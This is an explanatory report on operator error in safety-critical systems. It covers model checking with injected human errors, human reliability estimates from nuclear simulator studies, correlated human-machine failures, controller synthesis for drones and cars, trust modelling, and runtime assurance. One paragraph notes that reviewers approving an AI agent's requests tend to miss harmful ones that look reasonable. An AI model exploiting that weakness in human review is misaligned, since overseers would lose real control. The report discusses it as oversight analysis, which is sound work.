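The first problem was in a model of a radiation therapy machine, based loosely on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine has an electron beam mode for shallow tissue and an X-ray mode for deeper tissue. The X-ray mode needs about 100 times as much beam current, so a spreader moves into place to weaken the beam and make it uniform. Without the spreader, the dose can be lethal. The property to verify is that the beam never fires at X-ray power with the spreader out of place.

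In the 2012 study, this property always held when the operator followed the procedure. With one error allowed, the search returned a path in which the operator wants the electron beam but presses X instead of E. The operator notices the X-ray settings on the screen, goes back and presses E. The spreader moves out of the way before the power has fallen, and the operator confirms the settings and fires while the beam is still at X-ray power.

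The operator noticed the mistake but corrected it too quickly for the machine, which created the danger. This would have counted as a success in an experiment that measured only how often operators notice a wrong setting. When Bolton and colleagues excluded this slip from the search, no other single error led to the violation. They changed the design so that the beam could not become ready until its power matched the selected mode, and the new design passed with up to four errors.

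The 2019 method found the same problem after visiting 702,048 states in 2.71 seconds. The repaired design passed again when checked against the longer list of errors, but with at most one error allowed.

The second case was a pump that delivers pain medication on the patient's request, within limits that a practitioner programs. The search took 12,811 seconds (about 3.6 hours) and found that the pump would deliver the wrong prescription if the practitioner entered an incorrect value. The corrected design makes the practitioner review the prescription before the pump starts. A search of 1,198,592,964 states of this design found no single error that led to the wrong prescription. However, the proof does not cover a practitioner who types the wrong dose and then approves it without reading it, because those are two errors.

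For the third case, Bolton and colleagues modelled a procedure for Apache attack helicopters. A border crosses the area, with friendly targets below it and hostile ones above. The pilot selects a location from the flight computer, flies there, reads the location over the radio to request clearance, and fires if cleared. The safety property they checked is that the pilot never fires at a target while the helicopter is below the border. When the pilot followed the procedure, the search found no violation.

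The researchers then ran a separate search for each part of the task, allowing errors only in that part. The 56 searches took about 34 hours and found 39 erroneous behaviours that led to friendly fire. Each search that found one finished within 90 seconds, so the searches that found none took nearly all of the time. Each successful search returns only one path to friendly fire, so there may be more than 39 ways for the procedure to fail.

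Many of the 39 are variations on the same failure, and they fall into ten general kinds. In one kind, the pilot fires by mistake, which is possible in any armed aircraft. In seven others, the pilot gets clearance for one place and fires at another, for example after flying to the wrong location or reading out the wrong one. This points to a weakness in the procedure, because clearance depends on the location the pilot reads out and nothing ensures that this is where the helicopter is. A request that automatically included the helicopter's position might help, but the researchers did not test a redesign.

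One of those seven kinds, in which the pilot remembers the wrong location and gets clearance for it, matches real friendly-fire incidents involving Apaches. This is good evidence the method can find failures that actually happen. The evidence for the other nine kinds is weaker. The researchers considered them plausible, but found nothing similar in accident reports and had no helicopter to test them in.

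### Deriving errors from a theory of the operator

Error generation takes a correct procedure and introduces errors at every point, even where people are unlikely to make them. A cognitive model instead derives errors from a theory of how people choose their actions. The model represents the operator's goals, beliefs about the machine and rules for deciding what to do next.

The 2013 review by Bolton and colleagues describes a cash machine that Paul Curzon and co-workers analysed in this way. In their model, the customer's main goal is to get cash, with secondary goals such as getting the card back and taking a receipt. The customer may stop once the main goal is met, and the machine returned the card after the cash. Using a theorem prover, the researchers found that the customer could take the money and leave the card behind. Psychologists call forgetting a step that comes after the main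 goal is achieved a post-completion error. The researchers then changed the design so that the customer has to take the card before the machine dispenses cash, and proved that the new design did not have this problem.

An error generator could also find a customer who leaves the card behind, but only as one omission among many. The cognitive model explains why people make this particular mistake, and the explanation suggests that changing the order of the steps would be more effective than telling customers to be more careful.

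Researchers have extended these models to include how noticeable a prompt is, how much the user has to think about, and the user's habits and impatience. Other researchers built a model of air traffic controllers that separates scanning the display, classifying what is there, deciding and acting. They used it to check which stage could lead a controller to miss a conflict between aircraft or create a new one.

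A cognitive model, however, produces only the errors that its theory implies. It is also harder to build than a task model, and engineers are less likely to have one already. Nobody had compared the two approaches on the same systems by 2013, and in 2019 Bolton and his co-authors still listed the comparison as future work. For now, error generation is probably better for a broad search for weak points, and a cognitive model for understanding a mistake that people keep making.

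### Life support on the space station

A study for the European Space Agency tried to combine the two approaches on a working system. *Verification Models for Advanced Human-Automation Interaction in Safety Critical Flight Operations* (Wortelen, Sievi and Javaux, 2014) analyses the life support system of Columbus, the European laboratory on the International Space Station, using models of the operator, the displays, the automation and the air flow. The researchers studied this system because the log of problems on Columbus included procedures that had failed when operators carried them out, as *A Methodology for Analyzing Human-Automation Interactions in Flight Operations Using Formal Verification* (Javaux, Wortelen and colleagues, 2014) explains. They suspected that operators were starting these procedures while the automation was in the wrong mode.

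The analysis supported this suspicion. One procedure for the fans gave different results depending on the system's starting state, and its instructions did not list the valid starting states. The researchers proposed adding these states to the instructions and giving procedure writers a checklist so that new procedures would not omit them.

To look for further weaknesses, the researchers added errors where theories of human error predicted that operators would go wrong. They found that operators were unusually likely to confuse items on the fan display. The procedure told operators to verify their work, but the verification steps were prone to the same confusion, so they would probably miss the error. Treating the verification as independent of the original error would be the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of a car and its driver. One proposed repair was to split the display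 in two.

The order of the checks also mattered. In the analysis, a skipped command was more likely to go unnoticed when the operator checked each command straight after giving it than when the operator gave a series of commands and verified them all at the end. The study's summary gives no reason for this, but an operator who loses their place might skip a command and its check together.

These comparisons of likelihood come from the researchers' error model, not from counts of what operators did, so they are better for choosing between designs than for predicting failures. The study is still useful evidence because it examined equipment in service and led to specific proposals. Wortelen and colleagues concluded that experts in operations, human factors and the system itself were still needed to choose the questions and turn the results into design changes.

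### What limits these searches

The most obvious limit is the size of the system. With the 2012 method, the number of states grew exponentially with the maximum number of errors. Checking one small test model, with 16 possible actions and a maximum of eight errors, used up all the memory on a computer with 16 gigabytes. With the 2019 method, the number of states grew only linearly, but the rate depended heavily on the size of the task. Each extra error added about 56 states for a task with one action, about 4,500 for two actions and about 30 million for four. The analyst may therefore have to keep the maximum low for a large task. In the 2019 study, Bolton and his co-authors allowed only one error for the radiation machine and the pump. Such a search can miss accidents that require several separate errors.

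The analyst also has to describe the task correctly and model the machine and its surroundings by hand, although software translates the task model and adds the errors. Even on Columbus, where the procedures already existed as computer files, some steps were written in ordinary prose and had to be translated manually. Trying out a counterexample on the real device may expose a mistake in the model, but analysts can't do this when the check finds no counterexample.

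Bolton and his co-authors also noted in 2012 that the search abandons a path when the modelled operator reaches a situation the task model does not cover. A real operator would try something, and as Bainbridge argued, handling unforeseen situations is a large part of why operators are there. The models also tend to replace time with a sequence of steps, so they can represent a driver who brakes one step late but not one who brakes 0.8 seconds late. Most include only one operator.

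Finally, the search treats every generated error as equally possible. The 39 ways to cause friendly fire are unranked, so an analyst cannot tell from them whether to first address a pilot misremembering a location or a pilot skipping the radio call. Some researchers have combined model checking with estimates of how often people make mistakes, but this requires error rates from another source.

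## Estimating how often operators fail

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people make the errors that a model checker can only show to be possible. It is best established in nuclear power, where engineers build a probabilistic risk assessment of a plant, a model of how equipment and human failures could combine to damage the reactor core. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 100 years of operation and the crew responds wrongly one time in 50. Together, these failures would damage the core about once in 5,000 years. Engineers can estimate how often the pipe breaks from equipment records. The crew's chance of responding wrongly, called a human error probability, is harder to estimate because most crews never face the accident outside a simulator.

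### From a task to a probability

The analyst starts from a human failure event, such as "the crew does not isolate the leaking steam generator in time". In most methods, the analyst then breaks the task into steps, gives each step a base error rate, and adjusts that rate for conditions such as time pressure, training and the quality of the displays. The analyst then combines the adjusted rates into one probability, allowing for the chance that one failure makes the next more likely.

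THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), one of the older methods, treats human errors much as an engineer would treat valve failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a simpler method, SPAR-H. As Boring and Blackman describe it, the analyst starts with a preset error rate, one for thinking and another for acting, and multiplies it by eight factors, most of which have set values for normal, degraded and severely degraded conditions. NRC guidance adds a step to account for dependence on earlier failures and sets a minimum value for the result.

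CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method) classifies each step by the kind of mental work it involves. A revised version by Bedford and co-workers, which Bolton, Zheng and Kang (2021), in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, set out in full, is simple enough to work through by hand. The analyst rates nine conditions: the organisation, the working environment, the machine's interface, the procedures, the number of simultaneous goals, the time available, the time of day, experience and teamwork. The score S is the number of conditions that improve performance minus the number that make it worse. The error probability is

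P(error) = 10^(C + aS² + bS + c)

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of the base error rate, and a, b and c are constants fitted separately for each kind of mental work. For carrying out an action, C is −2.412, a is 0.0065, b is −0.2860 and c is 0.4079. If four more conditions help than hinder, S is 4 and the exponent is −2.412 + 0.104 − 1.144 + 0.408 = −3.044. This gives a probability of about 0.0009, or one error in 1,100 actions. The same calculation for other scores and kinds of work gives:

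| Kind of work | Poor conditions (S = −4) | Balanced (S = 0) | Good conditions (S = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 19% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Interpretation | 57% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| Planning | 41% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Execution | 18% | 1.0% | 0.09% |

A nurse who reads a dose rate from a prescription and types it into an infusion pump can make an observation error while reading or an execution error while typing. If the two errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 0.3% on a ward with good conditions and 33% on a ward with poor ones.

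The result therefore depends heavily on the score, which also relies most on the analyst's judgement. Changing one condition's rating from helpful to harmful lowers S by two, which roughly triples the rate of execution errors if S starts at 4. The formula also gives every condition the same weight, so plenty of time can cancel out a confusing display even if more time wouldn't help anyone understand it.

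### Comparing predictions with real crews

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compared such predictions with what crews did. Thirteen teams of analysts, nearly all using different methods of human reliability analysis (HRA), predicted how 14 licensed crews would handle accidents in a full-scale control room simulator at Halden in Norway. The crews did not know which accidents to expect. The staff who scored the crews had not seen the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before learning how the crews had done.

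One accident was a ruptured tube in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor heats separate water to make steam. A rupture lets radioactive water into the steam side, so the crew has to work out which generator is leaking and isolate it. In the harder version, a steam pipe also broke and the usual radiation readings were missing. The other accident was a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. The generators normally carry heat away from the reactor, so if the crew cannot restore the supply, it has to cool the reactor by "bleed and feed", an emergency method that releases hot water from the reactor while pumping in cold.

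| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Notice a leaking relief valve within five minutes of closing it | 7 of 7 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators run dry, with two false level readings | 7 of 10 |
| Isolate the ruptured generator in time, without the usual radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
| Isolate the ruptured generator in time, with the usual readings | 1 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators run dry, with correct readings | 0 of 10 |

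The second task shows why the hard versions were hard. Crews were supposed to start bleed and feed when the level in two of the three generators fell below 12%, but two gauges had stuck above that level. To catch the fault, someone had to notice that two of the readings had stopped falling for no apparent reason, while the crew, one member short, was busy trying to restore the water supply. Only one of the three successful crews recognised that the gauges were wrong. The other two started bleed and feed because they had unintentionally raised the reactor pressure past a separate limit. A count of successes does not distinguish these two crews from the one that understood the problem.

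The analysts' predictions for the tube rupture tasks differed by a factor of up to about 100, even after the assessors set aside the highest and lowest prediction for each task. For the loss of water supply, the predictions differed by a factor of ten or slightly more. Many methods underestimated how often crews would fail at the hardest tasks. Some analysts assumed that crews following the emergency procedures would diagnose the problem correctly. Others described the difficulties well but did not raise their failure probabilities to match. No method was consistently pessimistic, which undermines the practice of using a supposedly pessimistic method to screen out minor risks.

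The study is a much better test of high error probabilities than of low ones. If none of 14 crews fails, the 90% range for the true failure rate runs from about 0.01% to 13%, so predictions of 0.02% and 10% would both be consistent with the result. NRC therefore gave more weight to whether the analysts ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty and whether they foresaw the problems the crews ran into.

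The assumption that one failure makes the next more likely also led to poor predictions. Most teams predicted that crews who had not started bleed and feed before the generators ran dry would often fail to start it before the core was damaged. All seven of these crews started it in time. Once the generators were empty, the level readings became flat lines at different heights, which made the faulty gauges easier to spot. The standard rule for dependence is based on whether the crew, procedure and location are the same. These had not changed, but the information reaching the crew had.

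Nearly every team in the Halden study used a different method, so the study could not separate the effects of the method from those of the analyst. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) therefore had nine teams apply four methods, with at least two teams for each. The analysts could also visit the American plant and interview its trainers, which the Halden teams could not do. Four crews from the plant took part.

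The predictions for most tasks still differed by a factor of 10 to 30. For the easiest task, a routine tube rupture that all three tested crews handled successfully, they differed by a factor of about 1,000. Overall, the predictions varied less than in the Halden study, and most followed the tasks' order of difficulty. The visits may have helped, but some analysts had taken part in both studies and may have learned from the first.

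Two teams using the same method could reach similar totals for different reasons, with one expecting mistakes in diagnosing the problem and the other expecting mistakes in carrying out the response. A plant manager would want to know which, since mistakes in diagnosis might call for a better display and mistakes in the response for easier controls. Teams also differed in how they divided the work. For the routine rupture, one team estimated error rates for 14 steps and another for only two. After interviewing trainers about the hardest task, one team concluded that the crews' experience would help them, and another concluded that the crews' training was inadequate.

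That hardest task required crews to stop the reactor's coolant pumps and start a backup pump before the seals overheated. In the simulator, the seals reached the limit after about seven and a half to eight and a half minutes, and none of the four crews started the backup pump. Under one method, changing the assumed time from seven minutes to nine raised the error probability from 0.01 to 1, so a reasonable estimate that was off by only a minute or two could drastically change the result.

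Both studies suggest that human reliability analysis is more useful for finding and ranking weak points than for producing a probability that is safe to use directly in a risk calculation. The analysts who looked for specific ways a crew could fail often described what later happened in the simulator. But their probability estimates were not reliably better, because they had no sound way to turn a good description into a probability.

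### What newer methods change

The NRC and the US Electric Power Research Institute responded to the variation by developing a method that combined features of the old ones, which led to a family of methods called IDHEAS (Integrated Human Event Analysis System). IDHEAS-ECA, the version for assessing events and conditions at plants, divides the operators' work into five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. According to the NRC, the analyst identifies how each function could fail and which conditions would make that failure more likely, and software then calculates the probability of failure.

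This makes it harder to skip diagnosis, a common mistake in the Halden study. The base rates and the weights for the conditions come from a database of human error data, described by NRC, so readers can trace them to the original sources. These include simulator training for nuclear plant operators. NRC's *Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization*, which deals with digital control rooms, gives another reason for the new method: analysts now have to assess situations the older methods did not cover. Hunter, Pan and colleagues report that the NRC has begun using IDHEAS-ECA and is exploring replacing SPAR-H with it for assessing events at plants.

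Neither benchmark study included IDHEAS-ECA, so they cannot show whether it makes analysts agree. Analysts still have to choose the critical tasks and judge the conditions, and many of the differences between analysts in those studies arose in these steps. A shared database helps only if two analysts have described the task in the same way. It is also unclear whether error rates from reactor control rooms apply to someone supervising an AI system.

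### Adding error rates to a formal model

A human error probability is an estimate of how often a person will make an error, and a model checker can determine whether the machine would allow that error to cause harm. Bolton and colleagues combined the two approaches by adding CREAM's error rates to a task model that generates operator errors.

They tested the combination on two cash machines: one with the known flaw of dispensing the money before returning the card, and one that returns the card first. At each step, the model uses CREAM's probabilities to decide at random whether the customer makes an error of observation, interpretation, planning or execution. Misremembering something counts as an observation error, for example, and pressing the wrong key as an execution error. When an error could take several forms, the model treats them as equally likely. Instead of asking whether the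 customer can ever leave the card behind, the researchers could ask how likely it is:

P = ? [F (Task = Done ∧ Cash = Taken ∧ Card = Left behind)]

The P asks for the probability that the customer reaches such a state.

A full calculation ran for more than 24 hours before using up the computer's 128 gigabytes of memory. The researchers then used statistical model checking, which counts the failures in many random runs of the model. For the machine with the flaw, 25,000 runs took 37 seconds. The customer left the card, the cash or both in 7.3% of them, with a 99% confidence interval of 6.9% to 7.8%.

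The predicted chance of taking the cash but leaving the card was 4.5%. Ratwani and Trafton found a rate of about 5% in experiments on post-completion errors like this one. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because Bolton and his co-authors say that nobody knows exactly how often the error happens at cash machines. They also had to score the conditions, and they chose 4 because most people know cash machines well. A score of 3 would have been about as defensible, and it would have raised the four underlying error rates by 50% to 75%.

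The comparison between the two designs is more convincing. The machine that returned the card first had a significantly lower chance of keeping it, as expected. But its overall failure rate fell only to 6.4%, because the modelled customers still made other mistakes. Bolton and his co-authors acknowledge that these rates seem high for such a familiar task, but argue that getting the order of the designs right matters more than the exact percentages. The correct order is enough to choose between two cash machines, but showing that a pump kills fewer than one patient in a million requires accurate rates.

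Sampling can easily miss rare failures. If a failure happens once in a million runs, there is only about a 2.5% chance of seeing it in 25,000 runs. Running the model for longer would help, but the estimate would still depend on error rates that analysts can disagree about by a factor of ten.

The method also treats only the person's behavior as random. The cash machine in the model always works as designed, but a driver supervising an automated car or a radiologist reading scans with software has to deal with a machine that sometimes misses things.

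### When the machine and the person fail together

Multiplying the machine's failure rate by the person's can badly underestimate how often both fail together, as in the earlier example of the supervised car. One reason is that the cases the machine misses are often harder than average for the person too. A faint tumour is hard for both software and a radiologist to see, and fog can hide a stopped car from both a camera and a driver.

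Suppose that the machine and the person each have some chance of failing on every case, and that within a single case the two failures are independent. Then

P(both fail) = average machine failure rate × average person failure rate + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two failure rates rise and fall together from case to case. It is positive if the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for the person, zero if the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly. Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues applied this reasoning to computer-aided mammography, in which software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray for a human reader.

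An invented example shows how large the effect can be:

| | Share of cases | Machine misses | Person misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 90% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.002% |
| Hard cases | 10% | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| All cases | 100% | 0.59% | 6.8% | 0.25% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.59% × 6.8%, or about 0.04%. The true figure is 0.25%, roughly six times higher. The difference of 0.21 percentage points is the covariance.

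The person misses 6.8% of all cases but 43% of the cases that the machine misses. The person is therefore a much less reliable backup for this machine than their test results suggest.

Hard cases account for more than 99% of the joint failures in this example. Making the machine perfect on easy cases would cut its average failure rate from 0.59% to 0.5% but would hardly change the joint rate. Halving its failures on hard cases would nearly halve the joint rate. Doubling the share of hard cases to 20% would nearly double the joint rate, even if the machine and the person performed as well as before on each kind of case. A measured joint rate, such as one from a randomised mammography trial, therefore applies to other hospitals only if their patients are similar.

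A machine is much more valuable if it tends to fail on different cases from the person. If the two averages stay the same but the person misses only 2% of the cases that are hard for the machine and 7.3% of the rest, the joint failure rate is about 0.017%. That is less than half the rate expected if their failures were independent, and one-fifteenth of the original figure. A buyer choosing between two equally accurate machines should therefore want to know which one's mistakes people are more likely to catch.

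The formula needs a further correction when the machine changes how the person behaves. The stopped Honda in San Antonio was not a hard case for an attentive driver, so sorting cases by difficulty would not have revealed the danger. The person's failure rate has to be estimated from people who are using the machine.

If automation bias raises the person's miss rate in those cases from 2% to 4% when they are easy and from 50% to 70% when they are hard, the joint rate rises from 0.25% to 0.35%. A test of the person working alone would not detect this change.

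Human reliability analysis can allow for all this if the analyst defines the failure event narrowly enough. "The supervising driver misses a stopped vehicle that the car has not reacted to" is a better definition than "the driver misses a stopped vehicle" because it includes the absence of a warning and whatever the driver has been doing while the car was in control. In the Halden results, one crew in 14 failed to isolate the ruptured generator in time when the usual readings were available, compared with seven in 14 when they were missing. An analyst who applied the first rate to crews without those readings would have underestimated their failure rate by a factor of seven, although the exact factor is uncertain with only 14 crews.

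For an AI agent that waits for approval, the operator's failure rate is how often the reviewer approves the agent's own harmful requests. Tests that plant obvious blunders among the requests can underestimate this rate because obvious blunders are easier to catch. A capable agent will make few of them, so the mistakes that reach the reviewer are more likely to look reasonable.

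## Designing automation for an unpredictable operator

Engineers use model checking to look for faults in an existing design. Repairing those faults can take several attempts, as it did with the MD-88's altitude capture. In synthesis, an engineer instead specifies what the automation can do, what the operator might do and which states the system must avoid, and software computes a rule of behaviour for the automation that meets the specification. If no such rule exists, the engineer has to give the automation more control or better information.

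As in model checking, the result depends on how the engineer models the operator, whose actions can be treated as random or as those of an opponent.

### Operators as chance and operators as opponents

A Markov decision process is a model in which the automation chooses an action in each state, and the action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so anything from the past that matters, such as how long the operator has been working, has to be part of the state. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. Once the strategy is fixed, only chance remains, and software can calculate the expected time or the probability of an accident.

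Suppose a drone can take a direct road in 10 minutes or a longer one in 11. On the direct road, the operator sometimes orders a detour that adds 8 minutes. If the operator does this one time in four, the direct road takes 12 minutes on average, so the longer road is better. If the operator does it one time in 20, the direct road takes 10.4 minutes on average, so it is better. The drone's best strategy therefore depends on who is supervising it.

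Often nobody knows these probabilities. The engineer can then treat the problem as a two-player game between the automation and the operator, who may make any choice the model allows. A winning strategy for the automation satisfies the property whatever the operator does. In the example, the operator might always order the detour, so the direct road could take 18 minutes and the drone should take the longer road. Planning for the worst choices does not assume that the operator is hostile. It gives a guarantee that also covers ordinary choices, but it usually reduces performance.

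### A drone that plans around its operator

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015; journal version, *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems*, 2016) applies both models to a surveillance drone. The drone flies between six waypoints on a road network, parts of which pass through restricted zones where flying is dangerous. The automation does most of the piloting. The operator steers the camera and makes the drone circle again if the picture is poor. At three of the waypoints, called checkpoints, the operator also chooses the next road.

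The operator's workload is low or high with equal probability. In the standard setting, the operator gets a good picture 90% of the time under low workload and 80% under high workload. After ten camera tasks, fatigue multiplies both rates by 0.7. A fresh operator therefore succeeds 85% of the time on average and a tired one 59.5%, or about 1.2 and 1.7 attempts per good picture. A less skilled operator starts with lower success rates.

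The general pattern comes from research on human performance, including a study in which people's response rates on a monitoring task began to fall after as little as three minutes. Bainbridge's figure was half an hour. Feng and colleagues had no data from real drone operators, so the numbers they used are fictional.

The drone alone has 63 states, and the combined model has about 60,000. A typical property sets limits on two expected values at once:

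E[mission time] ≤ v₁ ∧ E[visits to restricted zones] ≤ v₂

Software then looks for a strategy that satisfies both. For a mission covering three waypoints, the fastest strategy took about 400 time units, with an expected 0.75 visits to restricted zones. Avoiding the zones entirely took at least 1,040. An operator who sees this trade-off can decide how much delay to accept.

The best route also depended on the operator. When the aim was to save fuel, the best plan used 8 units if the operator always avoided restricted zones at checkpoints. If the operator was willing to enter the zones, the best plan used 5 units and flew through one. This second plan is optimal only because the property being optimized included fuel but not danger.

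Changing the operator's choice of roads affected the trade-off between time and danger more than changing their accuracy or fatigue did. If this holds for real missions, an engineer with a limited budget for studying operators should probably record which roads they choose before measuring how quickly they tire.

In the game version, the operator can choose any road at a checkpoint and could send the drone round the same loop forever. Feng and colleagues therefore added a probability that the operator leaves the choice to the drone. When this probability was zero, the worst-case expected time for the three-waypoint mission was about 3,500 units, almost nine times the fastest result with known probabilities.

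A compromise is to give a range for each probability, such as "the operator takes the direct road between 30% and 60% of the time". A wider range makes the guarantee more robust but the mission slower. If the mission is too slow, the engineer can find which end of the range causes the delay and study whether operators ever behave that way. The guarantee no longer holds if operators' behavior later falls outside the range.

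### Learning a driver from a simulation

Feng and colleagues wrote their operator model by hand. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, extract one from a psychological simulation instead. (HCPS stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems, in which people and computers jointly control physical equipment.)

Their process starts with a simulated driver built in ACT-R, a general computer model of how people perceive, remember and act. The driver follows another car along a single lane and watches the headway h, which is the gap between the cars divided by the driver's own speed. At each step, the driver changes the car's acceleration by

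Δa = k₁Δh + k₂(h − h\*)Δt

where Δh is the change in headway, h\* is the headway the driver wants, Δt is the time since the last step, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the driver reacts. The driver speeds up when the gap is growing or is already longer than desired.

The second step is to learn a simpler model of the driver, because current synthesis software cannot handle a full ACT-R model. A learning algorithm feeds the simulation sequences of headways, each at one of four levels, and records the responses. The algorithm treats two sequences as leading to the same state if the driver then responds the same way to everything it tries next. It then compares the simplified model with the simulation on random sequences and corrects any differences it finds. The resulting model had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and headway level.

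Active questioning can reach rare situations that might never appear in a log of ordinary driving. But random tests can miss differences, and no finite machine can reproduce the ACT-R driver exactly. The learned driver is also deterministic, so unlike real drivers, it always responds the same way to the same sequence of headways.

In the third step, the automation plays a game against the learned driver, the car ahead and errors in the sensors. It can act in three ways, depending on the headway and the time to collision (the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing):

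| Mode | When it applies | What the automation does |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Both values are above their warning levels | Accepts the driver's acceleration |
| Advisory | Either value is below its warning level, but neither is below its minimum | Alerts the driver to check the gap again |
| Intervention | Either value is below its minimum | Brakes |

The property is that the car never reaches the position of the car ahead before arriving at its destination. The solver found a winning strategy. A car that braked and never moved again would also satisfy this property, so Hajnorouzi and colleagues separately required that the car could reach its destination and that the automation braked only in response to a hazard. In their sample results, the automation braked when the driver tried to accelerate with almost no gap left. In two of the three rows where the automation was in nominal mode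 throughout, the acceleration applied unexpectedly differs from the driver's choice, but this may only reflect how the table records successive steps.

The last step is to test the strategy against the full simulated ACT-R driver. Any failures go back to the learning algorithm, which produces a better driver model for a new game. Hajnorouzi and colleagues had not yet applied this refinement loop and have no proof that it would ever reach a final answer, so their guarantee covers only the 13-state driver. A successful test would extend the evidence to the simulated driver, but extending it to people would require an experiment. In the published excerpts, every response by the simulated driver begins with attending to the gap, which the driver in San Antonio mostly was not doing.

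### Trust and workload as hidden states

Synthesis methods of this kind also assume that the automation can observe the operator's complete state. In practice, it can observe what the operator does but not how much they trust it or how busy they feel. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the automation instead keeps a probability for each possible hidden state and updates it whenever the operator does something.

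In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built such a model from an online experiment. Participants searched simulated buildings, half of which contained gunmen, after a robot recommended light or heavy armour. A search in light armour took 3 seconds, plus another 20 if gunmen were present. A search in heavy armour always took 7 seconds. Participants did not know that the robot was right 70% of the time.

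When the robot reported no gunmen, there was still a 30% chance that it was wrong. The average time with light armour was therefore 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds, 2 more than with heavy armour, so someone who knew only the robot's accuracy should have chosen heavy armour anyway. Participants trusted the robot more than its reliability justified. The fitted model estimated that 87% of them started in a state of high trust, and people in that state followed 98% of recommendations.

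The model has two levels of trust, inferred from whether the person follows the recommendation, and two levels of workload, inferred from how long they take to respond. If the estimated probability of high trust is 87% and the person then rejects a recommendation, the estimate drops to 13%. The drop is large because people in the low-trust state rejected 99.7% of recommendations. "Trust" in this model therefore means little more than whether someone is currently following the robot's advice. This may be enough to predict their next choice, but it is weak evidence of what they believe.

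Akash and colleagues then used the estimates to decide how much information the robot should show, from a bare recommendation to a set of seven thermal images. In tests with 197 more participants, the adaptive versions fell between the fixed low-information and high-information displays in both decision quality and speed. Always showing the images produced the best decisions but the slowest responses. Where a wrong decision matters much more than a few seconds, these results support always showing the images.

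People also differ in how their trust changes. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, asked 51 people to supervise simulated robots searching for survivors and to report changes in their trust. About a third lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, while about 8% did the opposite. Models for each group had smaller worst-case errors than a single model for everyone. For these two minorities, they also had smaller worst-case errors than personal models, apparently because people's behaviour changed between sessions and the personal models fitted the first session too closely. But 8% is only about four people, so the groups may look different in a larger study.

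### Whether a trust property can be verified

A designer might want to prove a statement such as "the operator will eventually believe, with probability at least 0.9, that the robot will complete the task". *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) presents a logic for such statements. The logic adds probabilities, beliefs, goals and intentions to the temporal logic used in model checking. It also distinguishes trust that another agent can do something from trust that it is willing to.

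Huang and colleagues proved that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every model and formula. A person's beliefs can depend on everything that has happened so far, so there is no limit to the number of possible histories to search, and the search may never finish. They also identified restrictions on the model and the formulas that make the problem decidable, and in some cases fast to solve.

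So software can verify some trust properties if the designer has a model of how the person forms beliefs. But the property in the example above is only that the operator will trust the robot, and the participants who followed a 70% accurate robot would have satisfied many properties of that kind. For safety, it matters more that the operator relies on the automation only when it is likely to succeed.

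### Runtime assurance

*From Trust-by-Design to Continuous Trust in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes checking the whole process as it unfolds, because a person's mistake can make it go wrong even when the software has been verified in advance. Runtime assurance also intervenes when danger is close. A simple monitor checks the system and triggers a switch that transfers control from the operator, or from complex automation, to a backup controller. Engineers can then focus their proofs on these simple parts.

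The proof rests on the idea of a recoverable state, from which the backup can still keep the system safe. Each part has its own requirement:

| Part | What the engineer must prove |
|---|---|
| Monitor | It measures the state accurately enough, allowing for sensor errors and delays |
| Switching rule | If the operator keeps control, nothing they do before the next check can make the state unrecoverable |
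| Backup controller | From every recoverable state, it keeps the system safe |
| Return of control | The operator gets control back only in a state that the switching rule would allow |

If the system starts in a recoverable state and all four requirements hold, every later state is also recoverable. The proof requires no assumption about what the operator will do, so it applies whether the operator is skilled, confused or unconscious.

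It does make assumptions about the equipment. Suppose a car travels at 74.7 mph (33.4 metres per second), the speed of the Ford in San Antonio, and that its backup brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a half-second delay. Its stopping distance is

33.4 × 0.5 + 33.4² / (2 × 7) ≈ 96 metres

The monitor must therefore recognise a stopped vehicle from at least 96 metres away. If it is reliable only up to 80 metres, the proof holds only up to about 67 mph. Making the monitor more sensitive might extend its range but could also make it brake for road signs. Ford chose to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed for this reason.

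### Auto-GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) applies this idea to fighter aircraft. Tight turns can make a pilot lose consciousness, and a busy pilot can lose track of the ground. DefenceTalk reports that between 1992 and 2004 the US Air Force had 34 accidents in which pilots flew F-16s into the ground, with 24 deaths. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

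The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) with Lockheed Martin and NASA. According to AFRL, the system uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground, and begins a recovery at the last instant. It pulls the aircraft up and, according to Asia Times, returns control to the pilot at a safe altitude. Intervening late lets pilots fly low on purpose, but it also leaves less margin for errors in the map or in the aircraft's estimated position.

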